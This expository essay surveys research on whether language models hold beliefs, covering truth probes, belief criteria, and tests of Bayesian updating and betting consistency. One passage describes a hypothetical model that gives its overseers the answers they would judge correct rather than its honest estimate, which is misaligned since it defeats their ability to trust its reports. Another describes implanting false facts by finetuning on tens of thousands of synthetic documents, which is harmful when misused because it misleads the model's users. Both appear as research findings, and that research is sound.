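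Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. As with Othello-GPT, a high score might mean only that the probe has learned to do the task itself. One check is to train an identical probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on a standard set of multiple-choice questions. The main probe, which could combine activations from many positions in the text, was right 87.98% of the time. With random labels it scored 28.24%, so it wasn't learning the task on its own. A linear probe scored only 31.85%, which shows that a probe can score poorly because it is too simple, even when the activations contain the information.

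A probe can pass such checks and still track the wrong thing. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. A probe that only detected whether the words in a sentence usually go together would fail in much the same way.

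### Looking for truth without labels

Labels also restrict researchers to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge opened before 1900. The researchers give the model the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations each time. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" case, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" version is. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

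consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, which the confidence term penalises. The confidence term alone would allow the probe to assign both versions a probability of 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
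| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the probe's overall estimate that the bridge opened before 1900 is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85. A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a total of 0.05, so the method sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, counting each group in turn as the true one, and reported the better result.

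The researchers tried this on six models, all now very old, and ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the test sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7%. The most interesting result came from UnifiedQA. When the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looks as if the model still represented the correct answer in some cases where it gave a wrong one. However, the wrongly answered questions didn't mislead most of the other models, so there was little to compare.

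### What else a probe might find

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that both Azaria and Mitchell's method and that of Burns and colleagues fail to generalise, and that there are conceptual reasons for this. They object that truth is only one of many features that satisfy the two terms in Contrast-Consistent Search, and that the method doesn't favour truth over the others. It looks for any feature that a sentence has and its negation lacks, or the reverse. Being true in the Sherlock Holmes stories is one such feature, since a sentence that is true in them has a negation that is false in them. Being something that most Westerners believe works in a similar way on ordinary questions, as does being both true and easy to verify.

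*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) tested a probe on questions about whether a review was positive or negative. The probe sorted them correctly, but when an opinion from a character called Alice was inserted, it picked up her opinion instead of the review's. Models do represent what characters think. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that if a capable model reads that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it answers "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. A probe could therefore find a state that tracks the beliefs of someone in the text, and a researcher could mistake that state for the model's own belief.

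Labels help, but a probe trained on them may still detect something other than truth. Researchers can label only settled facts, which are also accepted by scientists and easy to look up, so the best they can do is test rival features one at a time. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes such a test for the suggestion that probes detect likely sentences rather than true ones. A model assigns the false sentence "The city of Beijing is not in China" a higher probability than most true sentences of that form. The correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for a set of negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish. Truth probes often still worked on these sentences, whereas a probe for likelihood would have got most of them wrong.

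According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues attributed the trouble with negation to models having two directions related to truth. One is general and carries over to new topics, while the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't distinguish the two directions.

Newer probes also work on kinds of text they weren't trained on. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain statements to statements presented as chat messages. The probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time for Qwen 3 8B. Another probe, trained to pick out what people in an earlier era believed, had a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction. That counts against one of Levinstein and Herrmann's rival explanations,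 at least in these models, though the paper warns that truth probes may still be tracking coherence or likelihood.

However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the truth direction varies a great deal between layers, and that it emerges in earlier layers for factual questions and later ones for questions that need reasoning. Instructing a model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed how well the probes generalized. Probes now find something much closer to truth than they did in 2022, but a probe that works on statements about capital cities can't be relied on to work on a long argument.

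### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a truth-tracking state in a language model is like a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about things on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. One reason for attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it does so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. The model doesn't have to be right about everything. If we were trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we would start by assuming she was right about whether it was raining, not about monetary policy. A model trained on a vast collection of lies might have perfectly reasonable beliefs and still fail this criterion, because nearly all of them would be false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead,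 but decided that truth is much easier to test for.

Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. The method that reads its view of "Paris is in France" should also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, a model should not strongly believe both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, even though nobody knows which is true.

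Uniformity requires the state to take the same form across subjects. If a probe works for numbers and cities, researchers can try it on subjects where they don't know what the model believes. The evidence was mixed when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote. Marks and Tegmark had found that the truth direction could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the state in a way suited to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers then alter its activations to shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. Marks and Tegmark ran a more limited test, changing the activations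 for a statement and checking whether the model became less accurate at labelling it true or false.

The criteria are separate because a state can meet some and not others. Azaria and Mitchell's probes found something accurate but not coherent. A state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would be coherent but inaccurate about the real world. The component in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to familiar names affects what the model writes, but it doesn't track whether any statement is true. Researchers may also be able to read a state that has no effect on what the model does next. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) reports that steering models along a "belief axis" in their assessment of problems left their final solutions unchanged.

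Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include it partly for researchers' convenience, and that a model which tracked truth differently in different domains would in some sense still have beliefs. If a model stored arithmetic and geography in unrelated forms but reasoned well with both, it would be odd to say that it believed nothing just because our probes were too simple. A dispositionalist would drop the criterion.

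### How models measure up

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard tested models against all four criteria. They applied linear probes, with controls, to activations in the residual stream and to the outputs of individual attention heads. The residual stream is a running total that each layer of the model reads and adds to, and attention heads are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

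The larger models did well on accuracy and use. Uniformity depended on the training data, and probes trained on diverse sentences found truth directions that held across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. This fits *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which had earlier found that probes on attention heads consistently did better than probes on whole layers.

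Coherence was only moderate across the models. To measure it, Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on one set of data, tested them on others, and calibrated them. When a calibrated probe gives sentences a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them are true. Suppose such a probe gives 0.8 to "The bridge opened before 1900" and 0.4 to "The bridge did not open before 1900". These should total 1, but they total 1.2. The model might have no settled view about the bridge, or the probe might be measuring a mixture of truth and something else, as the early probes did with negation. Incoherent probe readings are therefore weaker evidence against belief than incoherent answers, because the error may be in the probe.

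Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. Mendozza and Søgaard's conclusion is reasonable for someone who already accepts such an account, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness. It also leaves open whether a model's truth-tracking states play enough of that role to count as beliefs.

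### Do internal findings need behaviour?

The search for beliefs inside models is part of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which aims to understand AI systems through their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. This requires more than finding out which concepts a model is using. Researchers who discover that the concept of a bridge is active in a model still don't know whether the model believes that the bridge opened in 1894, doubts it, or is considering what a user believes about it.

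Friedman and Duede also want to know when people can trust these systems and how to steer them, but they think the usual approach is too fragile. Researchers draw up a list of things that beliefs do, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and look for an internal state that does them. If the state matches the list for belief and no other list, they conclude that it is a belief.

Their main objection is that a state could match the list without being a belief, because it might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a family planning a building project might accept that it will cost the highest figure they have been quoted, while believing that it will probably cost less. This assumption guides their decisions and fits with their other assumptions,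 and people can accept claims about any subject in the same way. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while beliefs change with the evidence and otherwise stay the same from one context to the next. A probe trained on true and false sentences doesn't test for this difference.

Friedman and Duede also worry that probes find whatever researchers expect. In the work on Othello-GPT, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled each occupied square by the colour of its piece or by whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. If a model has different beliefs in different contexts, as philosophers who favour fragmentation suggest, a probe trained across all those contexts is also unlikely to reveal the differences.

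They recommend starting by observing behaviour across many realistic situations, and using internal methods alongside this. To test for acceptance, researchers would vary the stakes or the evidence and see whether the model still treats the claim as true.

The objection is strong against inferring belief from a single probe score. But researchers could also vary the stakes while running a probe, and the criterion of use already takes the model's behaviour into account. Behavioural evidence has its own weakness. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about rain, but they can't measure sunshine directly. An honest system would give its own best guess about the sun, while another might give whatever answer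 the developers would judge correct. Both would get the same rewards during training, so rewards can't ensure that the developers get the honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that no training strategy that gives feedback on behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is right.

Their theorem is about training, but anyone who infers beliefs from answers faces a similar problem. Two systems may agree on every question we ask but differ on the ones we can't check. Behaviour across many situations and evidence from inside the model are therefore most useful together, and some recent experiments use both.

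### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Researchers can more easily study what a belief does in a model if they can implant it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended. Others were conceivable but contradicted that data, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival tour. A third group were technical falsehoods that sounded plausible. The most blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

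Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest was to state the fact in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. Another was to edit the model's weights directly, as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted. They then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring the fact up all the time.

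To find out how deep the beliefs went, the researchers tested whether the model used them in tasks that didn't mention them. A model trained to believe that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. The researchers also challenged the beliefs by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the belief for four turns. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

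Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to apply the false facts in these indirect ways, though the worst falsehoods had less effect on practical tasks. Under pressure, prompted models often gave up the false claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent of it. The internal states of prompted models also differed from those for facts learned normally, whereas those of models trained on documents resembled them unless the false fact contradicted basic science.

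The prompted models look like a case of acceptance, because they acted on the claim when it was useful and dropped it when asked what they really thought. Slocum and colleagues' tests, which combine probes with behaviour across varied situations, can therefore separate two states that Friedman and Duede feared researchers would confuse.

Holding out in a debate is less clearly a sign of belief. A model that nothing could persuade would fail Cummins's test. But an opponent's arguments are weak evidence against 40,000 documents, and a person who had read only those documents might reasonably hold out too. A better test would be to give the model increasingly strong evidence, such as a thermometer reading from a cake that had burned, and see when it changes its position.

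The results were also uneven. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it correctly called the law false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about what such a model believes about gravity. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model is somewhere between believing the law and not believing it.

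*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the benefits of training without training a separate model for each fact. The researchers trained one model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, always putting the fact in a marked place in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat whatever appeared there as true. This worked better than prompting the original model. But the model still gave up the resulting beliefs when a user pushed back over several turns, unlike models trained on 10,000 documents about one fact.

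### Reactions to a late bus

The implanted facts came from documents that stated or assumed them. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method, based on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a person's reactions stem from a few core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable or unlovable. If the theory also holds for language models, training a model only on the reactions that stem from a belief should give it that belief.

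They trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on six core beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Each model had a separate version for each belief, trained on about 343 brief replies to everyday events such as a late bus. The replies were written as someone with that belief would react, but almost never named the belief. The researchers then tested the models with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply that a model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice. Their main results come from the questions least like the training material, such as why something had happened or what the speaker would do about it.

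Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. Training on neutral replies didn't produce this increase. The effect was also more specific than a shift toward gloomy or cheerful replies. When a model chose a reply with the same general tone as its training, it picked the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The exception was the belief that one is unlovable, where training increased replies expressing worthlessness more than replies expressing the trained belief.

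The effect also appeared in behaviour unrelated to the questionnaire. The researchers gave factual questions to models trained on the reactions of someone incapable and to models trained on those of someone capable. The two groups did about equally well when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was, the "incapable" models answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones on questions both could answer. A developer who judged only by the models' answers would wrongly conclude that the "incapable" models knew less.

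This is more ambiguous evidence of belief than the headline result suggests. On most items, the models still favoured the other five replies combined over the one expressing the trained belief. Models trained to think poorly of themselves also came to think poorly of Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, so what they learned wasn't really about themselves. The effect also hardly depended on the situation. Subtracting how much a model favoured each reply after a neutral opening reduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B from about 22 points to 6.1, and the remaining shift was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of what the model learned seems to have been a tendency to give a certain kind of reply to almost anything.

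That sounds more like a mood or a character trait than a belief, though Schwitzgebel, who compares beliefs to traits, might not see that as an objection. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. They did find something inside the models that fits the pattern. Adding the direction in which training had moved the activations to an untrained model reproduced up to 30–60% of the shift. They didn't test how the models respond to evidence against the belief, which would help distinguish a belief from a mood. Someone who merely believes she is bad at factual questions should begin to doubt it after answering twenty in a row correctly.

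## How well one belief predicts a model's answers and choices

Researchers can implant a belief in a model to study it, but most of a chatbot's apparent beliefs come from its ordinary training. Dennett counts anything as a believer if people can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, so on his view those beliefs should show up in what the model does. If a model believes a bridge probably opened before 1900, its answers and bets should reflect that, and it should reconsider when it gets new evidence. Models have done badly on several tests of this.

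### Updating a diagnosis

Bayes' theorem specifies how a credence should change in response to evidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models follow it, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. For each patient, they gave the model some of the measurements, such as blood glucose, and had it answer T or F to whether the patient was diabetic. They took the probability of T, as a share of the total for both letters, as the model's credence *p*. They then revealed the other measurements and got a new credence in the same way. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely those measurements were if the patient had diabetes (L₁) and if not (L₀). According to the theorem, the new credence should be:

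L₁*p* / (L₁*p* + L₀(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 0.3, L₁ is 0.4 and L₀ is 0.1, the new credence should be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.07), or about 0.63. If the model gives 0.9 instead, its credences are inconsistent, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

The models were often far from the right figure. Pal and colleagues averaged the squared differences and got 0.06 for Llama, or a gap of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, about 50 points. Their abstract gives the largest average difference as 30%, which may be compatible with the 50-point gap because squaring gives more weight to large errors. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements also made the model's credence a less accurate predictor of whether the patient had diabetes.

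These figures may make the models look worse than they are. The models often refused to state a probability in words, so they had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The probability a model gives to a letter can differ from a credence. Most people would also find it very hard to say how likely a particular set of measurements is. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor ways of measuring confidence.

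Other tests of updating have had mixed results. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models approximated Bayes' theorem well, with predictable deviations. Stronger evidence correctly changed their credences more, but the order of the evidence also made some difference, which it shouldn't. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* compared pre-trained models from five families and found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated roughly correctly in the early rounds of games but less well as play went on.

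*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models' credences mostly obeyed the rules of probability within one conversation, but that models often broke those rules across separate conversations. For example, a model's probabilities for all the possible answers might not add up to 1, or it might give the same event different probabilities when the event was described differently. Models that didn't reason before answering also failed to update their credences accurately, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the right answer.

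Following Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee good results. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence and measured how far each departed from the theorem. Some came very close to it, while others seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better than exact calculation on tasks that used the results. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a model underestimates how often healthy people have high blood glucose. If it applied the theorem exactly, it would be too confident that a patient with high glucose has diabetes, so it would do better to change its credence by less than the theorem requires. But in Pal and colleagues' data, the exact calculation predicted diabetes better than the model's own new credence for every model except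 GPT-4o.

A model that departs from Bayes' theorem isn't fully rational, but it may still be easy to predict. Fodor and Lepore made this point about a creature that draws the right conclusion 87% of the time. If a model always changed its credence by half as much as the theorem requires, an observer could work out its next credence as easily as if it followed the theorem.

### Bets on the wrong side

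Pal and colleagues also tested whether models act on their credences. They took 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers recorded each model's own probability, then showed it the market's probability and had it bet part of $100.

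Suppose the market puts the chance at 45.4% and the model at 55.4%. A standard rule for someone who wants their money to grow steadily is to bet this fraction of it on "yes":

(0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) = 0.183

The model should therefore bet $18.30. If it put the chance at 35.4%, it should bet on "no". Even a model that is bad at calculating amounts should pick the right side, but no model did so more than 79% of the time. Strong models such as GPT-4o often picked the wrong side more than half the time.

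The models could mostly work out which side of a bet to take. When Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at the wrong odds, only Gemma, one of the small models, ever chose the wrong side. Their bets on the forecasting questions weren't random either, since each model tended to pick the same side whether the researchers told it to maximise its average winnings or to follow the more cautious rule above.

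The models may have revised their estimates before betting. The betting prompt included the market's probability, which the earlier question had not, and an instruction to form an independent estimate. Suppose a model first gives a probability of 60% and is then shown a market probability of 80%. The bet that fits its first answer is "no". But at least 100 people had forecast each question, so a sensible agent might move most of the way towards their view and then have little reason to bet on either side. Such revisions can't easily explain why a model would bet against its first answer more than half the time, though, since a model with no preference should pick the side that fits that answer about half the time by chance. A habit of backing whichever outcome the market favours could explain it, if the model's own estimates were usually closer to 50% than the market's.

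The models did better when a user challenged their answers. A consistent model should be more willing to defend answers it is more confident in. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always kept its answers more often as its confidence rose. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average across four sets of questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to drop the answers it had seemed surer of. But on average, every model kept its correct answers more often than its incorrect ones.

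### Patients with the same stated risk

To show that a model bet against its beliefs, Pal and colleagues had to assume that it was trying to win money, as the prompt instructed. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared beliefs with decisions without assuming any particular goal. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model got 200 cases from each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

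Their main test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information about the patient that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of heart disease for each of a hundred patients, but diagnoses it in only some of them. The difference could be chance, but if the patients it diagnosed turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions must have depended on information that the 30% estimate didn't reflect.

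All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, most of them narrowly. Yamin and colleagues trained a separate statistical program to predict who was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the program's error by 15% on average for Llama, but by about 5% or 6% for the other models.

They also tested whether the models' decisions shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with such a shift but didn't establish it. The only clear failure was Llama on the fever cases.

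A model can do well on both tests and still give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that a patient smokes, and a 30% chance of heart disease if the patient smokes and 10% if not. It should then give an overall chance of heart disease of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 18%. Yamin and colleagues found that models often gave a figure noticeably different from the one their other answers implied. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not necessarily more consistent in this way, so a stated probability can predict a model's decisions well even if it doesn't fit with the model's other probabilities.

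### One number behind sixteen answers

These experiments treat the answer to one question as the model's belief, but even a person's answers can vary while their belief stays the same. Someone who is fairly sure that a bridge is Victorian might put the chance at 70% one day and 80% the next. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead treat a belief as something hidden that each answer expresses imperfectly. They tested whether a single number for each case could predict all of a model's answers and decisions about that case.

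They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- Medicine: the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf: the model reads a transcript and judges whether a certain player is one.
- Social science: the model reads two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether version A produced the higher average response.

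For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions and had the model reason before it answered each one. Three questions asked how likely something was, such as the patient having kidney disease. The model answered one with a number from 0 to 1, another on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the third by choosing one of five ranges. The other 13 questions asked for a decision between two options, such as whether or not to screen the patient. One of these left the standard for the decision up to the model, while the other 12 set it through a threshold, a bet or a comparison of costs.

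For example, the prompt might tell the model to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3%. It might instead offer a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Or it might state that failing to screen someone with the disease is twice as costly as screening someone without it. If *p* is the probability of disease, these come to the same thing:

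- Threshold: screen if *p* is at least 1/3.
- Bet: the average gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points, which is more than zero if *p* is more than 1/3.
- Cost: on average, not screening costs 2*p* and screening costs 1 − *p*. Not screening costs more if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which is true if *p* is more than 1/3.

An agent that cares only about the average result should therefore make the same choice each time. Smolin and Wilder also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

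### From the hidden number to a choice

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z* and interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they relate it to the probability P that the model says yes:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(*z* / (1 − *z*))

β is how sharply the model's choices respond to *z*, and α determines the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose the model should screen patients whose risk is at least one in three. Two models might both switch at that point but differ in how reliably they do so:

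| Degree of belief (*z*) | Chance of yes if β = 4 and α = 2.77 | Chance of yes if β = 1 and α = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 67% |

The model in the middle column nearly always makes the choice its degree of belief calls for. The model in the right column tends to make the correct choice but often makes the opposite one.

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes yes more likely. The test would mean little without some such restriction, because one number can encode any set of choices. For instance, the digits after the decimal point in 0.1011001 could list seven decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. That number would predict the decisions perfectly but would be nothing like a belief. If *z* is a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, a higher *z* should make the model more likely to screen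 the patient, whatever the standard. The model's stated probabilities set the scale of *z*, because the formula for them assumes that they equal *z* on average.

The researchers fitted these formulas to most of the cases and set aside 20% for testing. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did this in reverse, predicting the answers from the decisions.

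### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable ones, if the model answered differently in two cases, the predictions put the cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. The scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general ability. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or letting the formula take a more flexible shape, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

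They then made the test harder by predicting decisions of a type, or in a domain, that they hadn't used to fit the formula, such as predicting bets after fitting it only to thresholds and costs. The predictions for the most capable models still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, while those for weaker models became much less accurate. Success on this test is better evidence of belief than the original scores, because a belief should help an observer predict what a model does in new situations. A formula fitted separately to each question could be picking up a habit specific to that question.

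For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so an observer hardly needs 16 questions. It was a much poorer predictor for weak models.

Some models still gave answers that seem to conflict. A model might say that a patient has a 60% chance of kidney disease but turn down the two-to-one bet, which would gain 0.8 points on average. Smolin and Wilder looked for the value of *z* at which models switched from no to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the point specified in its instructions, however the instructions expressed it. Weaker models were further off, and many needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to say yes under an equivalent threshold. This may be rational, since someone who dislikes risk might do the same. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees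 of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities.

The comparison may make some weaker models look slightly better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which a model answered all 16 questions in the required format. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 63% of the Werewolf cases, and its behaviour in the rest may have been less consistent.

### How both sets of results can be right

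Pal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two groups tested different models. Pal and colleagues used older ones, and Smolin and Wilder also found that less capable models often fail to act on their beliefs. But ability can't be the whole explanation. Among Pal and colleagues' seven models, the more accurate ones were only moderately better at betting in line with their beliefs, and in some settings the models with more realistic confidence were worse at it.

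The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned before every answer and had the same information each time. Pal and colleagues' models gave some of their credences as a single letter and saw the market's probability only when they bet.

The most important difference between Pal and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder is what they count as a failure. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.4 in a claim and turns down a two-to-one bet on it, because it accepts such bets only above 0.5. By Pal and colleagues' standard, the model has acted against its belief. Smolin and Wilder would estimate the 0.5 threshold from the model's other choices and could then predict that it would turn the bet down. On their account, the model has one fairly stable belief and expresses it imperfectly in numbers and decisions.

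This explanation doesn't cover the results on updating. Smolin and Wilder compared different answers about the same evidence and didn't test whether the model's degree of belief changed correctly when the evidence changed. A model could have a definite view of every patient and still revise it badly after a blood test.

### Reading a decision from the right place

Researchers can also create an apparent inconsistency by misreading what a model wrote. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared the decision in their written reasoning with the move they made. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the decisions it could read for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the program read the decision from a labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The phrase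 search used the last phrase it recognised, so if a model decided to raise and then mentioned that calling would be best with a weaker hand, the program could record a decision to call.

The low figures show only that models do what they have just written, because the labelled line and the move came in the same response. Pal and colleagues' test was harder because the model stated its belief and placed its bet when answering different questions.

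Wang found a larger gap between the models' reasoning and their decisions. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated that it had a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7% for matching the bet to be worthwhile. It also stated the rule that it should raise if its chance was more than five points above what it needed. But it only matched the bet, because it considered its hand marginal. About a third of the errors that Wang could interpret were like this, and 99.5% of those were too cautious. If Haiku had been unable to compare the numbers, it should have erred in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, these errors fell from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%.

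Haiku's caution is similar to that of some of Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, which were reluctant to bet. In both cases, an observer who knows about the bias can predict what the model will do, but will often be wrong if they assume that it follows its stated rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner, another model Wang tested, misapplied its own rule in only 8% of its interpretable errors, so an observer has to learn each model's biases separately.

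### What one-off decisions leave out

A hospital's risk calculator might do very well on Smolin and Wilder's kidney test. It computes one number from a patient's profile, and a programmer could easily have it apply thresholds, bets and costs. Yet few people would say it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could answer that the calculator works only for kidney disease, whereas a language model can also make judgments about werewolves and survey experiments. Bennett's unity condition favours the model for the same reason, since a simpler description than belief is enough for the calculator. But this answer depends on the model's range, and each decision in the experiment is still much like the calculator's. None involves the sort of flexible action that made it natural to say a coding agent believes a file is missing.

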